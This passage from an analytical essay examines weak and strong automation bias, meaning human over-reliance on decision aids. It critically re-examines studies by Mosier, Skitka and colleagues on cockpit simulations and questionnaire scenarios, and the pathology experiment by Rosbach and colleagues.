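# Weak and strong automation bias and the epistemic authority of machines

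## The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output when evidence within reach contradicts it. It arises with decision aids, which alert, diagnose or recommend while a person keeps the final decision, such as cockpit warning panels and software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. These aids are generally accurate. Errors occur when an aid is wrong, or silent when it should have raised an alarm, and the person goes along with it. Psychologists began to study these errors in aviation in the 1990s, and researchers have since reported them in medicine and military operations.

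*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias that can lead to the same mistake. In weak automation bias, a person follows an automated aid without consulting the evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the person is aware of that evidence and follows the aid anyway. The names are recent, but the distinction is much older, and so is the debate over which form explains most of the errors that researchers observe.

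### The engine-fire simulation

Jovchevski and colleagues take their first example from a flight simulation in which pilots faced an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. By their account, 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

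The original study is Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, and its details are less certain than the two percentages suggest. In their abstract, the researchers describe a simulated engine shutdown and a comparison of two electronic checklists with the usual paper one. They give no percentages or number of crews, and they don't suggest that a checklist recommended the wrong engine. Degani and Palmer (1991) had already presented what is probably the same experiment in *Electronic checklists*. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine four-leg trip in a simulator at NASA. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand, while the other marked completed items automatically. If the researchers divided the crews evenly, four crews flew with each of the three checklists, and 75% against 25% would mean three crews against one.

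The trade article *Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) gives the same two figures in a different form. It reports that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down "an engine", against 75% of crews with "auto-sensing equipment", but does not identify the study. Shutting down an engine does not necessarily mean shutting down the wrong one, and a figure for crews is not a figure for pilots, so the result seems to have become more specific between the simulator and the later literature. It still illustrates what can happen, but it is nearly worthless as an estimate of how often pilots follow bad advice, and a gap of two crews, if that is what it was, could easily be chance.

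Mosier and colleagues' 1992 conclusions concerned attention more than obedience. They warned that some checklists discourage crews from gathering information, because crews read the state of the aircraft off the checklist instead of the aircraft's own systems. They expected the same effect from asking crews to carry out the steps from memory. If so, the pilots who shut down the engine had probably not looked at the instruments that would have stopped them. Jovchevski and colleagues describe the pilots as "disregarding contradictory cockpit indicators", which sounds more like they had looked, and the number of shutdowns is consistent with either explanation.

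### Errors, checking and complacency

Researchers classify the errors by whether the person acted or failed to act. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as in the engine shutdown. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alarm sounds, although the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.

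Verification means checking the aid's output against other sources before acting on it. The work this takes depends on the system. In the simulated life-support system used in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), an operator could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes call for. Someone who rarely checks a very reliable system when little is at stake is not complacent, so calling someone complacent involves a judgement about how much checking would have been enough. The term belongs to research on monitoring, where a person watches a process that a machine runs. Automation bias entered the literature through research on decision aids, where a person accepts or rejects the aid's message. The two overlap when someone accepts a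 message without verifying it, so Jovchevski and colleagues say that weak automation bias resembles complacency.

Suppose a warning panel falsely shows a fire in the left engine while every gauge for that engine reads normal. In the weak form of automation bias, the pilot shuts the engine down without reading the gauges. In the strong form, he reads them, sees that they don't fit a fire, and shuts the engine down anyway. Omission errors take the same two forms. A pilot whose aircraft is drifting from its assigned altitude may never check the altimeter, or he may see that the aircraft is several hundred feet off and do nothing because no alarm has sounded.

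Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak or strong according to how much thinking it survives, not how much damage it does, since the engine stops in both cases. Weak bias arises from neglect, with little active assessment of the situation, while strong bias persists through some deliberation. That deliberation can range from simply registering the contrary evidence to weighing it and reaching a view of one's own. Strong bias therefore covers both a pilot who noticed a normal gauge and thought no more about it and a pilot who had concluded that there was no fire. An argument against the second pilot may not apply to the first.

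### Where the distinction comes from

The standard definition of automation bias fits the pilot who never read the gauges better than the pilot who read them. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline cockpits with electronic displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for omission and commission errors that come from treating automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An error therefore counts as automation bias only if a heuristic, or mental shortcut, produced it. The pilot who read the gauges did seek the information, so he fits only if the definition is stretched somewhat.

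Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier on automation bias for NASA through the mid-1990s. In her final report, *Automation*, Skitka defined commission errors as following an automated directive without verifying it or in spite of contrary indications. She considered two competing explanations. People might act before they look for other information, which she called "short-circuited analysis", or they might notice the other information but give it too little weight against the computer's. To tell these explanations apart, she designed scenario experiments that made the computer's information and the other information equally prominent.

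In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote, in a sentence quoted by Manzey and colleagues, that when a computer has given a cue, commission errors can result from "not seeking out confirmatory or disconfirmatory information" or from "discounting other sources of information". Cummings similarly wrote in 2004, in a definition cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, that automation bias occurs when a decision maker "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" and accepts the computer's solution as correct. Both passages use a single term for failing to look for other information and for discounting it.

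Cummings also discussed the Patriot missile system, which the US Army used in Iraq in 2003. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. As Jovchevski and colleagues retell it, the operators complied with the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. This comes close to "disregards", but it is a less clear case than the pilot with the gauges, because knowing that some displays are wrong is different from having evidence that a particular aircraft is friendly.

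Manzey and colleagues argued that the sentence from 1999 describes at least two sorts of bias, which should be separated. An operator who has obtained contradictory information and decides "for some reason" to trust the aid shows a decision bias in the strict sense, because the error lies in how he weighs evidence. An operator who follows the recommendation without verification has withdrawn his attention, which Manzey and colleagues thought corresponds directly to complacency. Some participants in their own experiments fit neither form neatly, because they seemed to open the right readings without taking them in, and so never became aware that the readings contradicted the aid.

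A lot of current writing still does not distinguish the two forms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It adds that people and organisations may favour the system's output "even in the face of contradictory information". This wording does not specify whether the person has read that information, so the definition covers both pilots. It may be precise enough for a policymaker who mainly wants to know whether a human reviewer will catch a machine's mistakes.

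Jovchevski and colleagues use the distinction for a different purpose, to explain what is wrong with each form. They associate the weak form with negligence. The strong form, in their view, involves epistemic deference, in which the operator treats the system's judgement as more credible than his own because it comes from the system. There is a separate literature on whether such deference gives a machine epistemic authority, the standing of a source whose word outweighs one's own reasoning on a subject.

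### When contrary evidence counts as accessible

Jovchevski and colleagues define both forms of automation bias as requiring evidence that contradicts the aid. A pilot who follows a mistaken automated navigation instruction while his flight instruments visibly disagree may show automation bias. If nothing contradicted the instruction, following it would be the same error but not bias, because he would have no reason to do anything else.

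But evidence can exist without being useful to the person who needs it, so the authors have to say what access means. They consider three readings. On one reading, evidence is accessible if the person is perceptually aware of it. That would be too narrow, since someone who never looked is unaware of the evidence, and so no case would count as the weak form. On another, procedural reading, evidence is accessible if the system makes it available somewhere. That would be too broad, since it would count a figure that an operator could find only by abandoning the rest of his work.

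They settle on inferential access, meaning that evidence is accessible if the person could, with "optimal cognitive effort given role-appropriate expertise", recognise it as contradictory. The standard depends on the person's job, so an engine reading that a trained pilot can interpret at a glance is accessible to the pilot but may mean nothing to a passenger. Evidence is also inaccessible if bad design or workload makes it unreasonably hard to reach, even if the information was technically on the system.

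This excludes some notorious cases from the concept. Lavender is a decision-support system that the Israel Defense Forces used in the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. Some commentators have called its use automation bias, because analysts reportedly approved targets with minimal scrutiny, at times after a few seconds each. Jovchevski and colleagues instead call the resulting killings wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, to the extent that nobody could reasonably expect the operators to have had time to verify a target or act on what they found. Their classification places the fault with the people who set the pace of work rather than in the analyst's state of mind, but it does not make the killings any less wrong.

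This boundary is hard to apply, though. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review lists workload and time constraints among the factors that affect how much automation bias occurs. If pressure makes people more biased up to some point, beyond which their errors no longer count as bias, then someone has to decide where that point is, and the word "unreasonable" does not specify it. Two investigators could agree on every fact about an overloaded control room and still disagree about whether its staff showed automation bias. The difficulty is worst for the weak form, where the question is whether the person could have been expected to look. In the strong form, the person already has the evidence, so the only question is whether he was free to act on it.

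Some people follow a machine against their own view for reasons other than trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers on risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which courts use to predict future offending. Many respondents did not think the tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so lowered their personal and professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues find this deference troubling, but they attribute it to institutional incentives and distinguish it from automation bias.

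### Why the explanations compete

Accident reports and simulator scores usually record what people did or failed to do, such as shutting down an engine or not correcting a drift, and either form of automation bias can produce the same record. Asking people afterwards does not settle which form was involved. Aviation Today describes a trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false message from the EICAS, the cockpit system that displays engine data and alerts. On a questionnaire after the trial, the same pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the rule, but they may have broken it by not looking for other signs, or by looking, finding none and shutting the engine down anyway.

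There are two explanations for this gap. According to what Jovchevski and colleagues call the cognitive-heuristic account, people save mental effort by relying on the aid's message instead of searching for information themselves. According to the overtrust account, they trust the system more than its reliability warrants. Both accounts fit much of the evidence. For example, a person may leave a gauge unread to save effort or because he is sure the computer is right. It is much harder to explain as a shortcut why a pilot would read a gauge, understand it and overrule it, and the dispute depends on this observation.

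To make that observation, an experimenter needs a record of what people looked at, or of what they believed before the advice arrived. Jovchevski and colleagues use one study with each kind of record. They illustrate the weak form with an experiment on electronic prescribing, in which medical students who received wrong advice sampled less of the information that could have shown it was wrong. They illustrate the strong form with an experiment in which pathologists made their own estimates first and then, in some cases, gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from an AI system. Neither design was common in the early aviation work. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey still found only limited evidence on whether commission errors come from how people weigh information or from a failure to attend to it.

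## The view that people follow machines because they do not check

Mosier and Skitka based the cognitive-heuristic account on the cognitive miser hypothesis, which holds that people make decisions with as little mental effort as they can. On this view, people who follow a faulty decision aid mostly do so because they never looked at the evidence against it.

To check the false fire warning, a pilot has to remember which gauges bear on a fire, find them, read them and compare them with the message, all while flying the aircraft. The message gives him an answer at once, and similar messages have nearly always been right, so he treats it as if he had checked the gauges himself. Similarly, a pilot who expects an alarm for every problem has little reason to scan the gauges when none sounds. Skitka concluded that omission and commission errors are more alike than different, since both come from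 a loss of vigilance.

This account does not require people to think that computers are better judges than they are. Jovchevski and colleagues trace this point to a 2000 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which attributes automation bias to limits on how people process information rather than to beliefs about a machine's authority. A pilot could consider the warning panel less reliable than his gauges and still act on the panel because he has looked at nothing else. If this account is right, people should make these errors even when they know that the aid is the weaker source, and they should stop once someone shows them the contrary evidence. Skitka's 1998 report for NASA is relevant to both predictions.

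### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

In her first experiment, Skitka compared people doing the same task with and without an aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their main job was to keep a circle over a moving target with a joystick, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge moved into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. If they did not respond, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds.

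Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

The students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while the students with it missed 2.44. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student pressed nothing, so these were failures to notice, not wrong guesses. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

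Skitka's discussion of the results contains a figure that doesn't match her counts. She writes that the aided students were 65% accurate on the unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which makes them 59% accurate. The 65% is probably the rate of commission errors in the wrong place, since 3.92 out of six is 65%. Aviation Today's report on the version that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in a journal in 1999 gives 41% missed with the aid, 3% missed without it, and 65% of wrong instructions followed, all of which agree with the counts. The total scores also agree. The aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events, and adding 3.56 for the unannounced events and 2.08 for the misleading ones gives the overall average of 88.67 that Skitka reports.

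The students without the aid averaged 83.68, so the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it gave about eleven more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it didn't.

The comparison supports the cognitive-heuristic account in two ways. First, the evidence was easy enough to find and understand, because both groups had the same gauges and the unaided students caught 97% of the events that the aided students often missed. Second, the aided students knew that the gauges were better evidence than the aid. All of them recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate, and they underrated the aid they followed, estimating on average that it announced events 81% of the time and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%.

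The questionnaire that the students filled in afterwards complicates this. Those who believed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. Their belief had some basis, since the aid did raise scores. The strongest correlation, 0.66, was between commission errors and the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. A person can hand over a job without thinking that the other party is better at it. Aviation Today mentions research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, and suggests that people may do the same when their teammate is a computer.

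One result may favour the overtrust account. Skitka writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable were the least likely to make errors, but the numbers in her table have the opposite sign. Students who attributed more failures to the aid made fewer errors, so greater trust went with more errors. Skitka may have reversed the scale without mentioning it. If she didn't, the result still does not show that trust caused the errors, because the students gave their estimates after the flights. A student who hadn't been checking would have caught fewer of the aid's failures and remembered it as more reliable.

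There is also little evidence that people were saving effort. If the aid had spared the students work, they might have used their free attention to follow the target more closely, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the tracking task. They also rated the experiment as equally difficult and reported trying equally hard. Perhaps the saving was too small to show up in these measures, or the students didn't notice it. But the account's central claim is that people skip the search because it takes effort, and this experiment shows only that they skip it.

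Even the evidence that students skipped the check is clearer for omission errors than for commission errors. A student who did not respond to an unannounced event had almost certainly not noticed it. A student who followed a wrong instruction might never have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and obeyed the aid anyway, and the experiment did not record where students looked. Skitka acknowledged that this left several possible explanations for commission errors, and she organized the rest of her report around them.

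### Computer and gauges side by side

Skitka then removed the need to search. She gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and made sure the students understood what each indicated. If they still followed the computer, they would have to be discounting the gauges. If they showed no preference for the computer, the errors in the simulator probably came from not checking.

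In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka modelled the scenario on the 1992 engine-fire simulation. This choice lends some support to later retellings of the simulation in which the automation and the instruments pointed to different engines.

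Each student then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The computer and the gauges were each correct 90%, 80% or 50% of the time, and the nearest airport was either close or far. Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, so someone with no preference would average zero.

The best policy here is to follow whichever source is more reliable. Suppose that the computer is right 90% of the time and the gauges 80%, that their errors are independent, and that exactly one engine has failed. The chance that the computer is right and the gauges are wrong is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. The chance of the reverse is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. So when the two disagree, the computer is right about 69% of the time. If the percentages were swapped, the gauges would be right about 69% of the time.

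Most of the students chose this way. The average score was 0.01, and with 70 students and the spread Skitka reports, the true average could plausibly be between about −0.07 and 0.09. If the students had any general preference for the computer, it changed less than one choice in 18. The distance to the airport made no difference.

The scores were split, though, with clusters around 0.33 and −0.33. Skitka concluded that some people systematically prefer automated information while others prefer gauges. A less worrying explanation may be that students followed the more reliable source and had a mild preference that mattered only when the two were equally reliable, as they were in six of the 18 choices. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score exactly 0.33 by siding with the computer in those six choices, and exactly −0.33 by siding with the gauges. These scores match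 the two peaks, although students could have reached them in other ways.

Skitka also gave the students personality questionnaires but found little. Closed-minded students leaned slightly towards the computer in the aircraft scenario. In two later scenarios, students who disliked ambiguity and students who liked order leaned towards it. Each correlation was about 0.26 and none appeared twice, so Skitka did not count them as a replicable finding. All three traits belong to a single scale that measures how much people want a quick and definite answer, so the pattern may be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

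### A preference for doing something

In the aircraft scenario, both sources recommended shutting down an engine. In the simulator, the aid always prompted the students to act, while the gauges usually indicated that they should do nothing or something else. Skitka realised that people might have followed the aid because they preferred to act when uncertain, whether or not the advice came from a machine, so she wrote two more scenarios in which only one of the two sources called for action.

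For the first of these, 69 students imagined driving home late in a car with an on-board computer. Half of them read that the computer warned of an overheating engine and told them to stop, while the gauges looked normal. The other half read that the gauges showed the problem and the computer reported none. The average score was −0.01, so again the students showed no overall preference for the computer, but they did prefer stopping the car. In eight of the nine combinations of reliability, they favoured the computer more when it called for stopping than when it didn't. In a safe neighbourhood they tended to stop even when it was the less reliable source that indicated a problem, but in an unsafe one they had no clear preference.

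In the other scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a shift at a nuclear power plant when either the computer or the gauges, but not both, indicated that the reactor core was overheating. An emergency shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of homes for hours. The average score was again near indifference, at 0.04, because two groups leaned in opposite directions. When the computer indicated overheating, the average was 0.36, and the students followed the computer in about 68% of their choices. When the gauges did, it was −0.38, and the students followed the gauges in about 69%. They therefore chose to shut down the reactor about two times out of three, whichever source indicated overheating. They did so more often if they read that an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

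Skitka reports that individual scores in the nuclear scenario were spread evenly from −1 to +1. A student who shut down the reactor every time would score +1 in one group and −1 in the other, so this spread does not necessarily mean that some students always obeyed the computer and others never did.

The preference for action weakens the simulator's evidence on commission errors, because students may have followed some of the 3.92 wrong instructions more because they were told to act than because a computer told them. Jovchevski and colleagues report, from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends specific actions instead of only supporting a person's analysis. A preference for action would help to explain that. It also makes strong automation bias harder to identify. A student who reads that the gauges are normal and shuts down the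 reactor on the computer's advice looks like a clear case, but other students shut down the reactor because of the gauges while the computer reported that all was well. In many of these choices, it may have made no difference that the advice came from a machine.

### The limits of imagined cases

Skitka concluded from the three scenarios that people don't discount gauges when information from both sources is equally prominent, so the students who followed wrong instructions in the simulator must have failed to look at the gauges. This argument by elimination works only if people weigh a gauge they look at during a flight as they would weigh a sentence on a questionnaire.

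There are reasons to doubt that he would. The students had as long as they liked to choose and were not dealing with an engine fire. People's answers can also differ from their behaviour, as the pilots' answers about the false EICAS message did.

A more serious problem is that Skitka told the students how reliable each source was. A pilot has to judge this for himself and may get it wrong. If people discount their gauges because they overestimate the computer, giving them the correct percentages would remove the discounting from the results, even if it were common in cockpits. The scenarios therefore count against the idea that people favour a computer they know is the worse source, but people may still often favour one because they don't know it is worse.

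The first experiment fills part of this gap, because the students knew that the gauges were always right and still followed the aid. It is hard to see why they would have overruled the gauges if they had been looking at them. Together, the two sets of results make a reasonable case that most of those students did not look, although this remains an inference. The inference also leaves out people who look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

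### Telling people to check

Skitka found her conclusion encouraging. She thought designers and trainers should be able to make people look at the evidence, whereas correcting them would have been very difficult or even impossible if they had been discounting it. Another experiment in the same report tested how easy it is to make people look, and the results were less encouraging.

The experimenters gave the same flight task to 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in crews of two, and trained them in three ways. They told one group that it could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group that it must check every instruction. They gave the third group the same order as the second and also taught it about omission and commission errors, including why people make them and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the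 screen with every instruction from the aid.

The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Neither the extra crew member nor the on-screen prompt reduced errors of either kind. The co-pilots may have been too busy to help, since the experimenters also gave them 75 multiplication problems. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick state in the abstract of their journal article on crews and solo performers. Students told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 wrong instructions, those ordered to check followed 3.31, and those taught about the errors followed 2.59. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six.

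Students who were ordered to check every instruction still followed more than half of the wrong ones. If people followed machines only because they don't check, the order should have removed most of these errors. The students may have ignored the order, or they may have checked, seen that the gauge disagreed with the aid, and followed the aid anyway. The experimenters did not record which, so the result could reflect weak or strong automation bias.

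The contrast between giving orders and teaching people about errors may also be less sharp than it seems. If Skitka divided the 48 crews and 48 solo students evenly, each kind of training had 32. Given the spreads she reports, the gap of 0.72 between the group ordered to check and the group taught about errors is about one and a half times its standard error, the usual measure of how much such a gap would vary by chance. That is hard to reconcile with her statement that the two groups differed significantly. The gap of 1.25 between the first and third groups is about three standard errors and looks much more reliable. The order to check may therefore have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

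If teaching people about the errors works better than ordering them to check, the cognitive-heuristic account can explain why. People ordered to check still have a reason not to, because the aid is right nearly every time and each check seems like wasted work. Learning that others have made mistakes by following such aids gives them a reason to make the effort. But the same lesson would probably also lower their trust in the aid, so its success does not favour this account over the one based on overtrust. The lack of any effect on omission errors fits the idea of saving effort somewhat better, because a wrong instruction gives people a moment at which to check, while catching an unannounced event means watching the gauges all the time.

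### Accountability and records of checking

Mosier and Skitka also tried to motivate people to check. If people skip checking to save effort, they should check more when they expect to be held accountable for the result. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported two experiments with simulated flight tasks, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation were significantly more likely to verify that it was working correctly, and they made significantly fewer errors. Because the researchers measured checking as well as errors, these results support the account better than an error count alone would.

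It is uncertain, however, whether feeling accountable causes pilots to check their instruments. A conscientious pilot may do both without one causing the other. In their 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues tried to create accountability in pilots, but this did not significantly affect performance. The pilots' own sense of accountability emerged as important only when the researchers analysed the results afterwards.

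Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success in their 2000 experiment on accountability. In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) cites it as showing that accountability reduces omission and commission errors and improves people's performance when they supervise automation. Wilkins objects that in earlier experiments of this kind the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure, and that people comply more when such a figure is there. The participants might have been more careful because someone in charge was in the room, which is usually not the case at work.

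The result also allows two explanations of why accountable people make fewer errors. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Skitka and her co-authors describe accountability as pressure to take in more information and to combine it in more complicated ways. Taking in more information would correct a failure to check, and combining it more carefully would correct discounting. The 1996 evidence that accountable people verified more suggests that taking in more information was at least part of the reason.

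A 2017 electronic-prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues use to illustrate weak automation bias, recorded more directly what people looked at. Its 120 medical students looked at less of the contrary information when the advice was wrong, as the cognitive-heuristic account predicts. This result is an average, so it does not show that every student who accepted bad advice had skipped the evidence. It also does not show whether students looked at less because they wanted to save effort or because they trusted the software.

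The students in Skitka's simulator had to hold a joystick and follow a target, so they might have missed the gauges only because they were busy. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even when people had nothing else to do, in tasks such as detecting cancer in medical images and interpreting computerised heart tracings. A shortage of attention therefore cannot be the whole cause. When people have attention to spare and still skip checks, the reason must be the effort of checking or their confidence in the aid.

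According to Jovchevski and colleagues, participants in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment who believed that computers make better decisions were somewhat more likely to commit commission errors, but Skitka's team considered the relationship relatively weak. In earlier work by Skitka and colleagues, the same belief had strongly predicted whether people would comply with a computer's recommendation that contradicted the information they had.

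The researchers explained the difference by how hard the information was to get. In the earlier work, all the relevant data were easy to reach and required little vigilance, so people's beliefs about the computer could determine whether they relied on it. When information is harder to get, they argued, attention and effort matter much more than these beliefs. This is plausible, and it limits the cognitive-heuristic account to situations in which checking takes some work. But it is hard to reconcile with Skitka's scenarios, where the information was just as easy to reach and people showed no preference for the computer. The results may differ because the scenarios stated how reliable the computer was, which left little room for people's own beliefs about it.

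## The view that people trust the machine over evidence they have seen

On the overtrust account, people follow a faulty decision aid because they think it is more reliable than it is. A pilot may read a gauge, understand that it contradicts the warning panel, and decide that the gauge must be wrong. Skitka's scenarios could hardly have revealed this mistake, because they stated how reliable each source was. Supporters think people who must judge reliability for themselves tend to err in the machine's favour.

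Overtrust can also stop people from looking at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey, quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues, describe both complacency and automation bias as "conscious or unconscious responses of the human operator induced by overtrust". *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) is a news report on a Wharton School working paper. The working paper links high trust in AI to accepting its answers without critical thought, which made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

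This kind of trust leads to the weak form of automation bias, so the most relevant evidence comes from people who had reached a judgement before they received the advice. Ideally, the experimenter also records how confident they were and rules out anchoring, the tendency of the first number or suggestion people see to influence their later judgement. Anchoring can move someone's estimate towards a machine's number even if they never decided that the machine knew better.

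### Calibrated trust and overtrust

Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in Automation* is a standard source for the idea of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what a system can do. If a warning panel is right about engine fires 70% of the time, a pilot who treats it as right 95% of the time overtrusts it. Trust has to be calibrated to each task, because an AI model that reads breast tissue accurately may do badly on bowel tissue.

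Trust is a state of mind, but researchers often infer it from behaviour. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one has positive expectations of another, and overreliance as the behaviour that results from too much trust. It adds that people may rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time.

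Jovchevski and colleagues are less strict, describing overtrust as a "psychological, attitudinal and behavioral state". They would diagnose it by isolating other influences, such as time pressure, and then checking whether people's decisions with the system are right. This risks making the account circular, because if following wrong advice is the sign of overtrust, overtrust cannot also explain why people follow it. A single outcome is also poor evidence of calibration. A doctor who correctly believes that an aid is right nine times in ten, and always follows it, will make a mistake one time in ten without having trusted it too much.

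### What people expect of machines

A better test of the account starts with what people believe about machines. In 1998 Dijkstra and colleagues studied 84 students' opinions of advice from expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. The students judged identical reasoning to be more objective when the researchers credited it to an expert system than when they credited it to a person, so the label must have made the difference. The belief that expert systems are more objective could lead to overtrust. But the students only rated arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether people would give up their own judgement, how confident they would be, or whether anchoring would play a part.

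Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar belief in a 2002 study of a visual detection task. As Jovchevski and colleagues report it, most participants expected an automated aid to far outperform a human assistant. People may lose trust in a system when they see it make mistakes. But when the researchers explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Perhaps an explanation makes errors look like exceptions that a careful user would notice.

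This result is suggestive, but a rise in trust does not show that people came to trust the aid more than themselves. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grüzner, 2023) even cites the study as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice. The findings also concern trust in the aid as a whole. They don't show anyone abandoning a correct reading of a particular image, so we can't tell from them how confident such a person would be or whether anchoring would be the cause.

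In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell lies from truth with the help of an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and nobody told them so, their accuracy fell below what they could achieve alone. It recovered once the researchers revealed how well the AI did. The researchers attribute part of the problem to participants' expectations of what AI can do. The recovery is what one would expect if a mistaken belief about reliability was the cause, and it fits Skitka's finding that students who knew the percentages showed no general preference for the computer. But these results are averages, so they do not show how many participants had spotted a lie before changing their minds.

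Skitka's flight simulator results are harder to explain by overtrust. Her students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, so overestimating it can't be the reason.

### Pathologists who changed their estimates

Jovchevski and colleagues take their main example of strong automation bias from pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists usually do this by eye and often disagree. The estimate matters because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample has too little tumour DNA. The threshold for direct DNA sequencing is 25%, and Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of that threshold as the true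 figure.

The experts first judged 20 images without help. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI prediction on the screen. The researchers left this gap so that the experts would not carry over what they had learned. The AI was a real model that Rosbach and colleagues had trained on one set of breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest. Of the 31 experts who started, 28 finished, and most of these had more than 15 years of experience.

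The 28 experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 of them, they crossed the threshold from their own earlier estimate to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7%, and note that a 2012 review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other areas of medicine. The AI still made the experts more accurate on average. With no time limit, their estimates were off by 13.55 percentage points without the AI and 11.74 with it.

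The 7% probably understates how often experts gave in to bad advice. They could only make this error when their first estimate was correct and the AI was wrong, but Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 cases by all 560 estimates, including those in which the AI was right. They also conclude that the pathologists were largely unwilling to accept advice that contradicted their first judgement. This may be true, but they don't report how many first estimates differed from the AI's, so readers can't calculate how often the experts resisted.

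The 38 cases are also doubtful examples of strong automation bias. The experts had formed their own judgements two weeks before they saw the AI's predictions. Rosbach and colleagues describe a screen that showed the image, the AI's prediction and some explanation of it, and they mention no reminder of the expert's earlier estimate. An expert who had forgotten that estimate would not have known that he was contradicting himself. He still had the image, which was the evidence that mattered, but the researchers did not record his judgement of it that day before he saw the AI's number.

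Some experts would probably have changed their estimates without the AI. Someone who puts an image at 27% might put it at 22% two weeks later, and if the AI's prediction is 20%, the change will look like deference. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens, but Rosbach and colleagues describe no such group. These changes would add to both the good and the bad switches.

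The experts may also have changed their minds because the AI gave them a reason to. The screen marked the cells the AI had detected and displayed example images to explain its prediction. An expert who had missed some tumour cells might revise his estimate because the marks showed him those cells, rather than because a machine had produced a different number.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 bad switches as overtrust and the 29 good ones as cases in which reliance improved accuracy. But the experts did much the same thing in both, and they could not know in advance which switches would turn out well. If overtrust means relying on the AI more than its accuracy warrants, all 67 switches are relevant. The experts did slightly worse by switching than if they had kept their first answers, but if each switch were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 29 would occur about one time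 in three. These figures are weak evidence that the experts as a group trusted the AI too much, even leaving aside the objection that switching may be rational.

### What time pressure changed

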